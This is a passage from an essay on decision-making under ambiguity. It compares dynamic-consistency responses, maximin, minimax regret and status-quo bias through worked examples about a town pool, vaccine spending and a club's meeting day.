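Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, agrees that it is irrational not to foresee the change of mind, but not that it is irrational to refuse the survey. He points out that a theory can fully satisfy at most two of three conditions: unrestricted attitudes to ambiguity, dynamic consistency (carrying out the plan that looked best beforehand) and consequentialism (ignoring what can no longer happen).

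In Siniscalchi's view, a town that refuses the survey is giving up information in exchange for commitment. If the town could bind itself to a plan, a free survey could never hurt, because the town could commit to building the pool whatever the result. He also varies the example so that the information is useful, by making the pool worthless in profile 3. Without a survey, the town's best option is then the library, which has a lowest expected welfare of 3.33. If the town can bind itself, it runs the survey and builds the library in profile 3 and the pool otherwise, which raises this figure to 6.67. If it can't, it will build the library whatever the survey shows, so the survey doesn't help.

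Siniscalchi treats ambiguity aversion as a taste that a person may keep if she still has it after reflection. This defence is weaker for an agent acting for others, because other people bear the consequences of its taste. But a public body can often commit itself more easily than an individual. The town could announce before the survey what it will build after each result. It would then have no reason to refuse the survey, although residents might still ask why it doesn't reconsider once it knows that profile 3 is false.

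Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that the supposed inconsistency depends on an assumption about what the decision-maker expects to learn. If the town thinks it might also receive other information, its plan covers several situations, and its preference in one of them needn't match its preference beforehand. If it expects exactly this survey, Hill shows that dynamic consistency restricts the set of distributions it can hold. The set must combine every plausible probability of profile 3 (from 0 to 2/3) with every plausible probability of profile 1 if profile 3 is false (from 1/3 to 1). The pool's lowest expected welfare is then 0 and the library's is 3.33, so the town plans to build the library from the start. But the town must then give up its knowledge that profile 1 has probability 1/3, because that probability now ranges from 1/9 to 1.

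Hill also concludes that people who plan this way refuse information only if it would compromise other information they expected to receive. For example, the town might have time for only one survey and already plan to use it to find out whether profile 1 is true. That survey would guarantee a welfare of 10, because the town would build the library if profile 1 is true and the pool if it isn't. Replacing it with the survey about profile 3 would be a real loss.

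The conflict arises when the town ranks the library and the pool by their lowest expected welfare across the set of distributions. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, points out that an agent can keep a set of distributions and still avoid the conflict if it prefers an option only when every distribution favours it. The town would then have no preference between the library and the pool before the survey, and none after learning that profile 3 is false.

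The objection also does not apply to maximin or minimax regret over individual profiles, as long as the menu stays the same. A survey sorts the profiles into groups, one for each possible result. A plan's lowest welfare is the lowest across these groups, so choosing the option with the best worst case in each group also gives the best worst case overall. Likewise, minimizing the largest regret in each group minimizes it overall. The charge of inconsistency therefore applies to distributionally robust welfare but not to maximin welfare, the more extreme rule.

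### What the case for caution supports

The main argument for caution is that evidence rarely justifies a single probability distribution over other people's utilities. In the five-person example, no number of rankings could distinguish the "even" distribution from the "lukewarm" one. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, notes that economists have often simplified policy analysis by assuming that people have the same, self-centred preferences, although people may differ in what they want for themselves and for society. An agent that adopts such an assumption goes beyond its evidence, and other people bear the risk that it is wrong.

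This is a good argument for keeping a set of distributions, but it doesn't settle which one the agent should use to decide. In a 2012 paper about government spending on infrastructure, Manski compares expected welfare, maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret for a planner who only partly knows people's preferences and how productive the spending is. Lack of evidence would support maximin over all profiles only if the agent had no grounds for calling any profile unlikely. The agent usually has some, since a whole population is rarely indifferent among its options.

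Fear of a wrong probability distribution can also have unexpected results. In Mudekereza's model, a utilitarian planner who worries that people's beliefs are distorted, and who respects unanimity among people with the same tastes, adopts one person's belief instead of combining everyone's.

Another argument for ambiguity aversion is that the people affected didn't choose the gamble. A person may take risks with her own interests, but an agent needs a reason she could accept before it takes risks with them. However, she didn't choose caution either, and caution also has drawbacks. The agent could instead follow people's own attitudes to ambiguity. In experiments, aversion and indifference to ambiguity are both common and a liking for it is rare, so a compromise would be mildly cautious. But these attitudes concern ambiguity about what will happen to the person herself. In the five-person example,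 each person knows how much she likes option a, and only the agent doesn't. Her dislike of ambiguity therefore doesn't directly give the agent a reason to be averse to its own ignorance of her tastes. The objection about consent is more convincing when it comes from someone the decision may leave badly off, and it then supports taking the minimum over people instead of profiles.

In 2009, the British government had to decide whether to spend £1.2 billion on preparations for a new strain of H1N1 influenza, including enough vaccine for everyone. Rowe and Voorhoeve (2018) start from this case in *Egalitarianism under severe uncertainty*. In their view, policymakers should improve people's prospects, raise total well-being and reduce inequality, both in prospects and in how people's lives go. They argue that policymakers may also be averse to ambiguity, and examine when this aversion supports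 equality and when it conflicts with it.

For example, suppose one treatment will give Ann and Ben a utility of 10 each if it works and 2 each if it doesn't, and its chance of working is between 20% and 80%. A second treatment will give one of them 10 and the other 2, and each person's chance of getting the 10 is also between 20% and 80%. Each person's lowest expected utility is 3.6 under both treatments. But the second treatment always gives a total of 12, while the first treatment's expected total could be as low as 7.2. Aversion to ambiguity about the total therefore favours the second treatment, even though it leaves one person badly off, while concern for equality favours the first. If the agent could instead guarantee each person 5.9, there would be no inequality or ambiguity, and the total would be 11.8, only 0.2 less than under the second treatment. These aims support moderate caution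 about people's prospects, but not maximin over every possible profile.

Supporters of caution also point out that some mistakes are irreversible. Suppose a town is considering a pool that it could never remove. The pool is worth 10 if residents want it and −8 if they don't. Waiting a year lowers welfare by 1 but lets the town learn whether residents want the pool.

| Option | Residents want the pool | Residents don't want it | Lowest welfare | Largest regret |
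|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | −8 | −8 | 8 |
| Wait, then decide | 9 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Waiting minimizes maximum regret. It also maximizes expected welfare if the probability that residents want the pool is between 10% and 87.5%. If all the distributions an agent considers fall within that range, it can recommend waiting without being averse to ambiguity. Under maximin, the agent rejects the pool permanently, because waiting lowers welfare by 1 if residents turn out not to want it. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to keep options open, but an agent using maximin may not do so when waiting could lower welfare.

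### Can a coin toss remove ambiguity?

In 1961 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa objected that Ellsberg's bettor can remove the ambiguity by tossing a coin to choose which colour to bet on. A bet on urn B is then as good as a bet on urn A, so she has no reason to pay more for urn A.

Defenders of ambiguity aversion reply that it matters when she tosses the coin. If someone has already drawn the ball and hidden it, the toss gives her an even chance of winning whatever the ball's colour. If she tosses the coin before the draw, she is left with an ordinary bet on one colour, which was worth only $40 to her in the earlier example. She may therefore value the coin toss in advance at $40 as well. Gilboa and Schmeidler's model in effect puts the coin toss after the draw, which is why mixing can help. For someone who maximizes expected utility, the order makes no difference, because her chance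 of winning is 1/2 either way.

The five-person example raises the same problem. A lottery that picks a with probability 1/3 and b with probability 2/3 guarantees an expected total of 1.67. Once the agent has drawn an option, the guaranteed total is only 1 for a or 0.67 for b. An agent that averages these two guarantees values the lottery at 0.78, which is less than the 1 it could guarantee by choosing a. An agent that instead values the lottery at 1.67 would still prefer the lottery to whichever option it drew, so it would keep drawing unless it had committed itself to the result.

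People already have their utilities when the agent draws an option, so the situation resembles a toss made after someone has drawn the ball. This supports the figure of 1.67, but the figure is an average over possible draws, and the group will get only one of them. The agent can guarantee that average if it can divide a budget between a and b and people value the shares in proportion. If the agent must choose one indivisible option, the lottery makes the procedure safer on average, but the option drawn guarantees no more welfare than it would without the lottery.

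Randomizing can also give a reason to reject ambiguous options. Nehring describes a version of Pascal's wager with many rival gods. A secular life has a utility of −10 if one of the gods exists and 0 if none does. Following a particular faith has a utility of 9 if its god exists, −11 if another god does and −1 if none does. Someone might find any one faith worth the gamble. But if she chooses among 25 faiths at random, her expected utility is −10.2 if a god exists and −1 if none does, so a secular life is better in both cases. She has no evidence that favours one faith over another, so choosing one is as arbitrary as drawing lots, and Nehring concludes that she should live a secular life.

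### Is doing nothing the safe option?

Doing nothing also has a worst-case utility profile, though agents often treat it as a safe fallback and Bewley's rule does so explicitly by favouring the current option. Suppose a club meets on Mondays and could move to Saturdays, and the members' total utility depends on which of two profiles is true.

| Option | Profile 1 | Profile 2 | Lowest total | Lowest change from Mondays | Largest regret |
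|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep Mondays | 2 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Move to Saturdays | 6 | 7 | 6 | −2 | 2 |

If the club applies maximin to total welfare, it moves to Saturdays. If it applies maximin to changes from the current arrangement, it stays with Mondays, because staying counts as a change of zero even at the profile in which Mondays are bad for the members. If Saturdays are the baseline instead, keeping Mondays has a lowest change of −4, so the club moves. Minimax regret and expected welfare lead to the same choice with either baseline, because subtracting the same amount from both options at a given profile doesn't affect the difference between them.

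Someone might still defend the status quo because the agent knows more about it. In Manski's paper on infrastructure, the planner observes the outcome of the current policy. This may narrow the range of welfare that policy might produce, but not necessarily by much. If people work 30 hours a week under the current tax, the planner still doesn't know whether they are content or would be much better off with higher taxes and better roads. Knowing a policy's welfare more precisely also doesn't make the policy better, since welfare between 2 and 3 is worse than welfare between 4 and 9.

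Waiting may also keep other options open, as in the pool example, but only if they remain available. If the town will lose the site next month, waiting a year means never building the pool. In the influenza case, buying less vaccine would have saved money but left the country less protected if the pandemic had become severe.

Some people think an agent is more responsible for harm it causes than for harm it fails to prevent. This view supports inaction even when the agent knows all the probabilities, so it is separate from ambiguity aversion. The agent also has to decide how much more the harm it causes should count. If the club's two profiles are equally likely, moving could gain 4 or lose 2, so staying is better only if the club gives losses it causes more than twice the weight of gains.
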